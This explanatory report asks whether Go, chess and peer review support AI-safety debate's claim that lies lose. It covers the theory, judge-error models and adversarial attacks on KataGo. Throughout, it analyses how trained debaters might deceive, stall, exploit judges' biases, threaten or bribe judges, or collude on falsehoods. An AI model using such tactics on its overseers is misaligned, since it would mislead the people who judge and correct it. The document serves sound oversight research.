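# Do Go, chess and scientific peer review show that lies lose in AI debate?

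## The claim about lies, and how to test a comparison

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions that their human supervisors can't answer themselves. Two copies of a system argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner, and training makes the winning kind of argument more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

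Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, the training produces systems that merely sound truthful. Debate, the remedy proposed in 2018, has a second system point out the flaw that the rater missed. The criticism may also be flawed, so the first system can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something a person can check.

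### The game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Each system's reward depends only on winning.

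Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side can win only if the other loses. The system trains through self-play, debating copies of itself, so its opponent gets harder to beat each time it improves. After training, the system should have learned to open with an answer it can defend, so a user can take that answer without running the rest of the debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, the judge chooses Bali.

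All the ways the debate could have gone form a game tree, with a branch for every possible reply. The judge has seen only one path through it, in which nobody mentioned beaches or what Alaska is like in February. That path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters chose their moves well, so the theory assumes optimal play, meaning play that gets the best result available against the strongest possible opponent. If Alice was playing optimally and had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it.

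There is a proof that the game works for some questions, such as how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. Alice states a total for the whole range and a count for the lower half, and subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half Bob picked until they are disputing a single number, which the judge tests. A range of 2^100 numbers, about a million trillion trillion, takes a hundred rounds. The judge only has to subtract and test one number for primality, and Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start.

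The general theorem covers every problem in the class PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks proposed answers without an opponent to attack them can handle only the smaller class NP, where a correct solution is quick to verify. Irving and colleagues treat these results as analogies for debates with people. The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, and Bob has unlimited computing power to find the false half.

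### The claim

Outside such cases there is no proof, and the proposal rests on what its authors call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This report calls this the refutation claim. The authors add that whether the claim "is true for any particular setting is empirical." It could hold for one kind of judge and question but fail for another, and only experiments can show where it holds.

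"AI Safety via Debate" describes three further hopes if the claim about lies holds: that debaters will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can find this outcome, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

In their own small experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, but the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side's share fell to 74.4%. Neither program could fake a pixel, which greatly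 helped the honest one.

A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, restated the idea as a hypothesis about optimal play, which they describe as giving the argument most convincing to a human. They hope such play results in true and useful answers. This version is harder to confirm, because even if honest debaters beat casual liars, liars with more practice might do better.

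The hypothesis is still unsettled. In 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched an argument that a developer could use to show that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. One of its four premises is that doing well at debate implies being mostly honest. Two papers report differing results in their titles: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Theorists are also still changing the rules of debate, most recently in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

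### Who compares debate with what

Go is the main comparison in the 2018 paper. The program AlphaZero plays Go far better than people do, so a novice can't evaluate one of its moves. But if two copies of AlphaZero play the game out, the novice can see which side has the higher score.

Go also helped to inspire AI debate. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving recalled imagining one module to explain a system's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on with no clear end. Then AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, reached very strong play by searching through possible continuations of the game. Irving saw that if each module looked for flaws in the previous module's output, the whole stack became a zero-sum game, and machine learning was turning out to be good at those.

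Irving and colleagues mention chess mainly as one of several games, along with Go, shogi and the video game Dota 2, where self-play has produced impressive results. Irving drew the same parallel with self-play in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. The self-play results are a reason to expect that training will produce strong debaters, but they don't show whether those debaters will be honest.

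The paper compares AI debate to a courtroom, where experts explain details to judges and juries who know nothing of the subject. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the paper, also uses the example of expert witnesses arguing before a jury. But the paper lists differences between the two, including that a lawyer has to argue for the client, while debaters in its game choose their own answers and can both choose the same one, so neither is required to defend a falsehood.

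Irving and colleagues also want one refuted point to be enough to lose. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a side is penalized for leaving any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. The researchers suspect that judges will find their rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still be swayed by the moving one. They think how often courts get at the truth is worth studying for the design of debates, but they don't offer it as evidence that debate works.

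The comparison with science is harder to attribute to anyone. Researchers mostly make it in passing, and usually to support a method other than debate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues for recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate the next AI system. One of its examples is an AI that writes research papers. The paper says that writing a stellar paper is hard, but that "assessing the quality of a research result is often much easier" and peer reviewers do it routinely. It says little more on the subject.

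In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation. He cites as evidence that spectators can tell who is ahead in chess or football, and that review committees at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, agree with one another far more often than chance would predict. But he says this principle underlies debate only "to some extent", and that material constructed by an adversary may be a lot harder to evaluate. That caveat matters more for debate than for most methods, because a debater has an incentive to mislead a judge who can be misled. Irving and Askell do write about debate, but they mention peer review only as something that might improve the judges.

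None of these examples is quite about lying. The Go example concerns whether a weak judge can recognize a winner, and the record of self-play concerns whether training can produce strong players. Leike's point about peer review is that reviewing a paper takes much less effort than writing one. He estimates that a paper takes more than a thousand hours to write and about three to review, but reviewing could be just as quick if reviewers missed every fabricated result.

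### Testing an analogy

We can test how much a comparison proves by finding what causes the good result in the familiar case and checking whether debate has it too. If debate lacks that cause, the resemblance proves very little.

Irving and Askell built a website where two people argue about whether a photo shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photo, only the debaters' words, the rectangles they draw and one true pixel that each of them reveals. In informal play the honest debater usually won. A judge could make the honest debater win easily by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details of the photo as possible, because people have trouble inventing details quickly. An AI system might not have that trouble, so this advantage for honesty might not carry over to debates between AIs.

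The test also works in the other direction. In a forum discussion titled *ai safety via debate*, a reader asked whether a company could have two potential suppliers debate each other under these rules. The reader also asked why nobody has done it if it's possible, and what the relevant difference between AI systems and people is if it's not.

For Go, chess and peer review, six features seem to matter.

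1. A final check that nobody can argue with. In Go this is counting the score. Irving and colleagues make the point with a coin flip: if nobody ever reveals the coin, there is no use in debating whether it came up heads. In a debate in words the check might be a link to a scientific paper, or code that the judge can run. According to Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, evidence of this kind is why training debaters to win doesn't immediately turn into training them to make things up.

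2. A win that means what we want to know. What wins a debate is convincing the judge, and judges are prone to belief bias, the habit of grading an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. Irving and Askell suspect that there is a threshold. Good judges would get better with debate, while weak judges would have their mistakes amplified. They call this only an intuition, and don't know on which side of the line people fall.

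3. Opponents of matched strength. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she can tell lies that he can't refute. Self-play largely takes care of this, but two equal debaters can still both be too weak. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists, somewhere in the world. The opponent has to find it.

4. A full view of the evidence. Both Go players see the whole board. Debaters can lack something as basic as knowing what the judge is thinking. In an informal debate about computer science that Irving and Askell describe, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert never found out, and the judge sided with the liar. Irving and colleagues suggest going beyond what any Go player gets and letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works.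 Intentional lies would then be trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute.

5. Critics with a motive to find faults. The zero-sum reward is there to supply it. The authors considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, and saw that the two could then collude on statements that sound consistent and are false. Even with the right reward the skill may fade. Debaters who have become honest might forget how to catch a lie, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while.

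6. Enough time. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, and then they are over. A debate stops at a limit that somebody chose. If the last statement still swings the judge, the verdict depends on where that limit happened to fall. Irving and colleagues note that this is easy to measure, by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. Some questions will simply be too long for the limit, and for those they want a debater to be able to win by admitting ignorance and showing that the admission is justified.

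## The judge: why a novice can score a game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. At the end they count each side's points, which come mostly from the territory its stones surround, and the higher total wins. Choosing good moves takes years to learn, but counting a finished board takes very little skill. The game does have to be finished, though, and professionals usually stop once the result is clear to them. A novice looking at the board then might have no idea who was ahead.

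### Playing the position out

In Irving and colleagues' Go example, the question is which move is best in a given position. A novice can't judge the move that AlphaZero recommends, but can ask a second copy for a countermove. The countermove is just as hard to judge, so the two copies keep playing in turn until the game is over. The novice then counts the score and needs to check only that the players kept to the rules, without evaluating any of the moves.

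The count shows who won one game, but it also gives some information about the first move. A made-up position near the end of a game illustrates why. Black has two possible moves, and White has two replies to each.

| Black's move | White's reply | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Block | Black wins by 6 |
| Corner | Invade | White wins by 3 |
| Side | Block | Black wins by 2 |
| Side | Invade | Black wins by 4 |

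Alice says that Corner wins for Black. Corner can lead to Black's biggest win, so a novice might believe her. But Bob replies with Invade and White finishes three points ahead, which refutes her claim. If she had said that Side wins, Bob would have lost with either reply. Alice therefore does best by naming Side, the true answer, from the start.

The judge saw only one of the four possible endings. That was enough because a winning move has to win against every reply, so one good reply would refute the claim, and Bob had a strong incentive to look for one. The judge saves more work in longer games. With ten options at each of twenty turns, there are 10^20 possible games, but the judge still watches only twenty moves.

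If Bob is a weak player who answers Corner with Block, Black wins by six points and the novice counts them correctly, but Corner is still a losing move. One game is evidence about the whole game tree only if the players would have found the better replies. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said expert Go players constantly ignore moves that are very bad and would take a long time to analyze. The debaters likewise pick the path that causes the most trouble for the argument. If a strong opponent can't find a false step on that path, there probably isn't one elsewhere.

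Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, says this comparison helped change his mind. He had thought debate impractical because debates between people aren't very good at reaching the truth. He now thinks human debaters are too weak for one line of argument to be good evidence about the others, so judges rarely punish small errors, and the errors can compound. He suggests that a better comparison is a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every argument. A small error that got past such a team would probably be deliberate, and it would be fair to let it decide the debate.

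An honest debater will sometimes lose under such a strict rule because of an unlucky mistake. Ngo proposes running the debate many times, which AI systems can do but people can't. Repetition should correct for these mistakes, but not for a flaw that both debaters miss every time.

The novice's skill is also limited to the final count. Irving and colleagues consider a version of debate with a new pair of debaters at every step, so that nobody has to defend an earlier debater's lie. The judge would then have to score statements from the middle of the debate, which they admit may be much harder because an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in view. A player can make several bad moves and still win. Similarly, a reader of a debate transcript who believes everything the winner said is relying on statements that the judge may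 not have tested.

### What the theorem assumes

The PSPACE theorem formalizes the Go argument. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, that reads the question and the debate and outputs yes or no. "Fast" means that H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

With Alice alone proposing solutions, H is limited to the class NP. Add a reply from Bob, and the question takes this form:

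∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Alice wins a debate on question q if there is a statement x she can make such that, whatever Bob replies (y), the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate covers all of PSPACE. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of the problems in that class, so Go is an example of the theorem as well as an analogy for it.

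The theorem assumes that both players play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that they have enough turns. It also assumes that for any problem in PSPACE "we can choose a polynomial time judge" who makes perfect play give the right answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a judge we already have, such as a particular person, is suitable for the problem we care about. The inventors of Go supplied the right judge for their game when they wrote the scoring rules, but nobody has written such rules for deciding whether a policy is wise.

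Theorists have since addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* recounts, Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that debaters of equal but limited strength can run into obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. Protocols from 2024 and 2025 avoid the problem for some classes of question, and the 2026 paper strengthens the guarantees for one of those classes. All of this work treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions.

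In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still decide a debate. In a method they call cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a long calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, looks up Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it, and checks the step. Pointing to one place among a million takes about 20 bits, and the judge needs only three more to check it. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the judge's reading at around 20 bits, however hard the problem is.

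This saves the judge a lot of work, but if the judge misreads one bit of the pointer, it checks the wrong step. The debaters in this model are again all-powerful, and the paper lists as open problems what happens when they aren't, when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, and when the debate has to consult human values.

Irving and colleagues had already imagined a judge who could understand only three of a debate's hundred statements at a time. In theory, such a judge is good enough. An amateur can judge a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and then looking at the final score, without following the game. But the researchers thought that judging a debate this way would feel unnatural and might lead people to make more mistakes.

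### Winning and being right

The 2018 paper uses Go in two ways. In the first, two debaters disagree about whether a position is a win for the first player and settle it by playing. In the second, an amateur watches two professionals play one game and infers that the winner is probably the better player.

When the debaters disagree about who wins from a given position, they can play it out, and the score would settle the question if both played perfectly. When an amateur uses the score to judge which of two professionals is better, it is only a clue, because the better player can lose. Even strong Go programs have blind spots that much weaker opponents can exploit.

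A debate in words is like the amateur's inference, because the result is only a clue to the right answer. If the question is whether a medicine is safe, the result is that the judge found Alice more convincing than Bob. This is a fact about the judge, and it is evidence about the medicine only to the extent that true answers are easier to make convincing, which is the refutation claim itself. Go can't provide evidence for that claim, because the score in Go directly measures who won.

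Kovařík and Carey (2019) illustrate the distinction in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with two debaters who might argue over the solution to a system of equations, a game of Go, where to have dinner, or which of two immigration policies is better for society. The winner is easy to establish with the equations and the game, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but with the restaurant and the policies, a misleading argument can beat the right answer.

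Irving and colleagues hope to close the gap by having the debaters argue until their disagreement is small enough to check. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and names the first faulty line. Bob says the line follows from earlier results. The two argue until they agree on three statements about objects the judge has never heard of, and dispute only whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who can follow simple logic can decide that without knowing what the words mean. Alice can't switch to another line, because she said this one was the first mistake.

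That is about as close as a debate in words gets to counting stones. Even so, the researchers expect readers to feel uneasy about it, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. Mathematics is also the easiest case. A dispute about immigration contains many checkable facts, but the judge eventually has to weigh them against one another and can't do that by checking a final line of logic.

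### When the truth is the best move

Kovařík and Carey built a simple model to find out when the accurate answer is also the winning one. In it, a world is a list of facts, and the question has a true answer between 0 and 1. Each debater names an answer, then they take turns revealing one fact at a time, for N turns each. They can't lie about a fact, because the judge could check it. The judge knows how common each kind of world is and updates correctly on every fact, but doesn't account for the debaters choosing facts that suit them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

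This setting favors honesty. The first result is that if the true answer depends on no more than N facts, a debater's best strategy is to give that answer. Either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone, so the other cannot keep the judge from the truth.

The guarantee disappears if there is even one more relevant fact than the honest debater has turns to show. Suppose a claim is true only if four unlikely things have all happened, and they have. The honest debater uses its three turns to show three of them. The judge still considers the fourth very unlikely, so it concludes that the claim is false. The liar only had to use its three turns on irrelevant facts. Kovařík and Carey prove that in the worst case the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows.

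The model also produces debates in which the verdict keeps changing. Suppose the question is whether a machine has an odd number of faulty parts, and faults are rare. Each time a debater reveals a fault, the judge changes sides and is nearly certain that there won't be another. The verdict therefore goes to whoever revealed the last fault.

A liar can also stall. In the holiday debate, the passport problem ruled out Bali until Bob used a turn to mention the expedited service. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with many such problems, each improbable and each with an equally improbable solution. The liar raises them one by one, and the honest debater uses up turns answering them. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several turns to answer a single objection.

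Some questions are much easier to judge. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are, their weights add up. Each side presents its strongest arguments, the order doesn't matter, and there is a single best answer. If both sides present their strongest arguments first, the judge can stop early, once the remaining arguments are too weak for the side that is behind to catch up.

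Based on the model, a developer could check for errors without knowing the truth by holding the debate twice, with a different debater speaking last each time. Suppose the judge ends at 30% when Alice has the last word and at 70% when Bob does. At least one of those estimates must be off by 20 percentage points or more. A big gap is therefore a clear warning, but the two estimates can also agree and be wrong. In the example with four unlikely things, the judge reaches the same estimate in either order, and that estimate is as wrong as it can be.

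### A final check that is sometimes wrong

The judge in that model runs out of time but never makes a mistake of reasoning. Real judges do, and in the small Go position a single mistake can let the liar win. Suppose the novice judges three of the four endings correctly but miscounts the one after Corner and Invade, and gives it to Black. Neither of Bob's replies then refutes Alice's false claim that Corner wins.

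In a larger tree, the liar has more places to look for a mistake by the judge. If a liar can steer the debate to any of 100 endings, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that the judge would get all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A liar who knew where the mistakes were would therefore win about 63% of debates, even though the judge is right about 99% of randomly chosen endings.

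In this calculation, the liar has complete control, but in a debate the opponent has choices too. Suppose that after the liar picks one of 100 lines, the honest debater can choose between two endings. The liar now needs a line on which the judge gets both endings wrong. The probability of that is 1 in 10,000 for each line, so the honest debater's one choice cuts the chance that any of the 100 lines will work to about 1%.

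The honest debater's extra choice helps only if the judge's mistakes are independent, and people's mistakes often have a common cause. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. If the judge rejects both endings because they contradict something the judge already believes, having two to choose from doesn't help the honest debater.

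The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives a small demonstration of steering. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. A liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, particularly easily. Irving and colleagues attribute this to their rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rule didn't allow it. The researchers could see and explain this judge's weak spot, but with a human judge they might not know what to look for.

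A longer debate may not help, judging by research on game-playing programs. These programs usually can't search to the end of a game, so they stop at some depth, estimate how good each position is, and reason backwards from the estimates. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) describes a theoretical result: in a large class of games, searching deeper makes a program's decisions more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game.

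*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that earlier researchers found deeper search leading to worse choices in real games only in special cases, such as certain parts of chess. The effect is worst when each position offers many moves, when neighboring positions have little in common, and when the estimates of a position's value take only a few distinct values. A debate in words offers an enormous number of possible statements, and a verdict of win or lose has only two values. It is harder to say whether similar arguments tend to be equally sound. The success of deep search in chess doesn't show that extra rounds of debate will help a fallible judge of arguments.

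Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to write a rule for this situation. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may overrule the judge on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when her argument would survive any set of errors within that limit.

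Irving himself points out that it is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. A judge might be right about 99% of the questions people ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer toward very strange questions, and nearly all of those might fall in the remaining 1%. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could measure the fraction, since many of the questions we'd want to ask have no known answers to compare with the judge's. One reply was that on some questions we can get better answers with larger teams, more expertise and more time. Another was to keep raising the allowance for error until the system stops making progress, and then lower it a little. That would set the allowance by what still lets the developer make progress, which may not be what safety requires.

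*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* puts the burden on Alice instead, by letting Bob win if he shows that a small error could overturn her argument. For example, if she rests her case on 50 of 99 papers supporting a finding, then misjudging one of those 50 would be enough to lose the majority.

### How much persuasion can a judge withstand?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, doubts that the fraction of errors is small. In a comment on Ngo's post, he argues that people's ability to recognize good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search", and he expects it to fail beyond that point.

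Yudkowsky asks us to imagine an AI that produces sentences and a person who scores each one from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. Suppose the AI works as intended and its only goal is a high score. It is useful only if it finds sentences that score higher than a person's would, so it must search harder than a person can. Human brains evolved among other humans, and their defenses are probably about strong enough for human persuaders. Yudkowsky expects a much stronger search to find sentences that score well because they exploit the person giving the scores.

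His example is the early web. Pages that contained the word "omelet" were often about omelets, so a search engine that counted the word worked quite well. Then spammers learned to fill their pages with it. Counting the word had worked only on pages that nobody had designed to exploit the method.

He also gives an example in which a score is the sum of the true value and an error, both averaging zero, and the variance of the error is ten times that of the true value. If an item scores 11, we should expect 1 point to be true value and 10 points to be error. The item is still better than average, but far less good than it looks. If the errors are much larger in some places than in others, a search for high scores will tend to end up where the errors are larger.

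Ngo replied that he thought he agreed with all of this, and that it was one of his reasons for thinking debate could be valuable. He hopes debate will raise the complexity of the arguments that people can reliably evaluate. He accepts that debate eventually fails, but hopes researchers will have used it by then to find an alignment method that scales further. He says he has no strong intuition about whether they will.

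Another commenter, William_S, disputed how far the problem reaches. He gave the example of an AI that may output only single steps of a mathematical proof, with a person judging each step without seeing the others. He wouldn't expect the person's judgment to fail, because proving something harder takes more steps but not more complicated ones. Debate could work on other questions if researchers could break arguments into such steps. He didn't know whether that was possible, but thought it worth trying.

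William_S's reply seems better than Ngo's, which only delays the problem. William_S's would keep a powerful debater from putting more pressure on the judge than a weak one. It would make the judge's job much more like counting stones. But it applies only to arguments that can be broken into parts, and nobody has shown that arguments about policy or ethics can be.

Yudkowsky's example also leaves out the opponent that debate provides. While Alice looks for ways to manipulate the judge, Bob looks for ways to undo the manipulation. In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host, Lucas Perry, suggested that if one debater exploited a judge's bias, the other would point it out. Irving replied that it was an open question how much the debaters should know about the judge, since the knowledge makes them stronger players but might also reveal ways to attack the judge. Pointing out a bias would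 help with mistakes that people stop making once warned. If people keep making a mistake after the warning, both debaters have a reason to exploit it, and the result depends on which answer the bias happens to favor.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the same post, thought the Go example showed why debate wouldn't be enough. In Go we know the rules and the scoring, and need help only with the search. To use debate in the same way on moral questions, we would already have to be able to recognize a good moral argument, and the search will find any weakness in how we do so. He wrote that Go is fair because no stone can rearrange the board so that the opponent can't win. An argument might change a judge in a way that leaves the opponent unable to win. Kovařík and Carey mention bribes and threats, which a debater needn't be able to carry out as long as the judge believes them.

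When another reader suggested keeping to physics and mathematics, Steiner agreed that those were more objective, but thought a debater might still win by what we'd call cheating. Irving and colleagues would keep each statement short, so that manipulating the judge takes several turns and the opponent has time to point it out, but they admit they are uneasy about relying on this.

### How good does a judge have to be?

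In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe judges on both sides of the threshold they suspect exists. Honest debaters can help a judge who is biased but willing to adjust when somebody points the bias out, or one who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. If a judge is glad to hear anything that confirms a prejudice, though, the best strategy may be to say things that confirm it.

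One proposed test of whether debate corrects or exploits a judge's bias uses job applications. In a well-known experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with résumés that were identical except for the name, and employers called back more often when the name sounded white. A debater could tell the judge to ignore the name and look at the applicant's experience, or could play on the judge's fears. Researchers can see which happened without knowing whether the applicant deserves the job, because résumés that differ only in the name should get the same verdict.

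A vote among several judges shows how a threshold can arise. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result about majority votes. If eleven judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls to about 25% if each judge is right only 40% of the time. Voting turns a small advantage or disadvantage into a large one.

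The threshold is exactly 50% for votes, but nobody knows where it lies for debate. Irving and Askell warn that it may not be sharp, and there could be a very wide range between judges who are too weak and judges who are good enough. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. A developer would then have to show that the judges were good enough for each kind of question, but the questions that matter most have no known answers to test judges on. Experimenters have since measured judges' accuracy on questions with known answers, with mixed results.

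Judges might improve. Irving and Askell are encouraged by research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals for years, and a brief course in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later. They would like to find or train "superjudges" in the same way, but they don't know whether someone who judges well in one subject will judge well in another. If that skill doesn't carry over, a good record on testable questions would be little evidence of good judgment on other questions.

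Human time is expensive, so the plan is to train a model to predict people's verdicts and have it judge most of the debates during training. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving worried that this model might have to be about as capable as a person before it could judge well. Developers would then have to align the judge before they could use it to align the debaters. He hoped that checking one statement against the next would be much easier than producing a long argument, but called the question unresolved.

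## The result: what a win says about who was better

An amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can't evaluate their moves but can see who won. Irving and colleagues say that the winner "is likely better". The rating system that chess and Go players use lets us work out how likely that is.

### How much one game shows

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If the stronger player is ahead by d points, that player's expected score per game is

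E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Without draws, E is the stronger player's chance of winning, so it is also the chance that the amateur's guess is right. Watching more games makes the guess more reliable.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's chance of winning one game | Games needed for the majority to pick the stronger player 95% of the time |
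|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | about 33 |
| 200 | 76% | about 9 |
| 400 | 91% | about 3 |

One game is good evidence when the players are badly mismatched, but with a gap of 100 Elo points, the amateur judging from one game picks the wrong player more than a third of the time. Smaller gaps take far more games to detect. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which compares programs that play a computer card game, reports a margin of error of three percentage points after 1,000 games. By the Elo formula, a 53% win rate means a lead of about 20 points, so 1,000 games are barely enough to detect it.

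Strong chess players draw many of their games. Suppose the rating gap is 100 points and 60 games in every 100 are draws. To score 64 points, the stronger player must win 34 games and lose 6. The stronger player therefore wins only 34% of all games, but 85% of the games that aren't drawn (34 out of 40). A match also identifies the stronger player reliably in fewer games than it would without draws. After about 15 games, the stronger player will be ahead 95% of the time.

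A judge in a debate has to name a winner even if the debate was very close. If we settled each of the 60 draws by tossing a coin, the stronger player would win about 64 games and lose about 36, and nobody could tell the real wins from the coin tosses. Judges would give us more information if they could declare a draw or award a score.

Irving and colleagues have another reason to consider scores. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, because losing by forty points is no worse than losing by two. A losing debater has the same reason to gamble, whether on a subtle argument that may turn out to matter or on a lie. If the judge gave Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the opposite, she would have a reason to avoid gambles that lowered her average score. The drawback is that judges would have to supply more than a verdict.

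### The program that beat KataGo and lost to a novice

Elo gives each player a single number, which assumes that strength is transitive: if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. If each gap is 200 points, Elo predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time. Rock-paper-scissors shows that this assumption can fail. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, each always beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three would get the same rating, so Elo would predict an even score for every pair.

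There were reasons to think that Go at the highest level was different. In theory, an idealized form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

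The researchers trained an attacking program against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, so the attacker could specialize in beating one opponent. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see how KataGo would respond, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

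The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, which was playing without search, by exploiting the way it passed. KataGo would pass because it estimated that it was far ahead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points under the rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost every game. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness.

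The second attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues think a person who had played Go for a few months might find the move that saves the ring.

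KataGo gets stronger when it searches more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions it is much stronger than any human, yet the second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. More search reduced its losses, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on a very good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and let it search a billion positions from each, and it chose a losing move every time.

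The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it. It also played the public online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. Its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of more than 600 Elo points, so someone who saw only those games would conclude that it was the best Go player in the world.

People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others have since beaten several Go programs the same way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo's rating at about 5,100 when it searches 4,096 positions. The highest rating any human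 had reached was 3,877. By the formula, a player with that rating should score less than one point in a thousand games against KataGo.

### Attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with a ring. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

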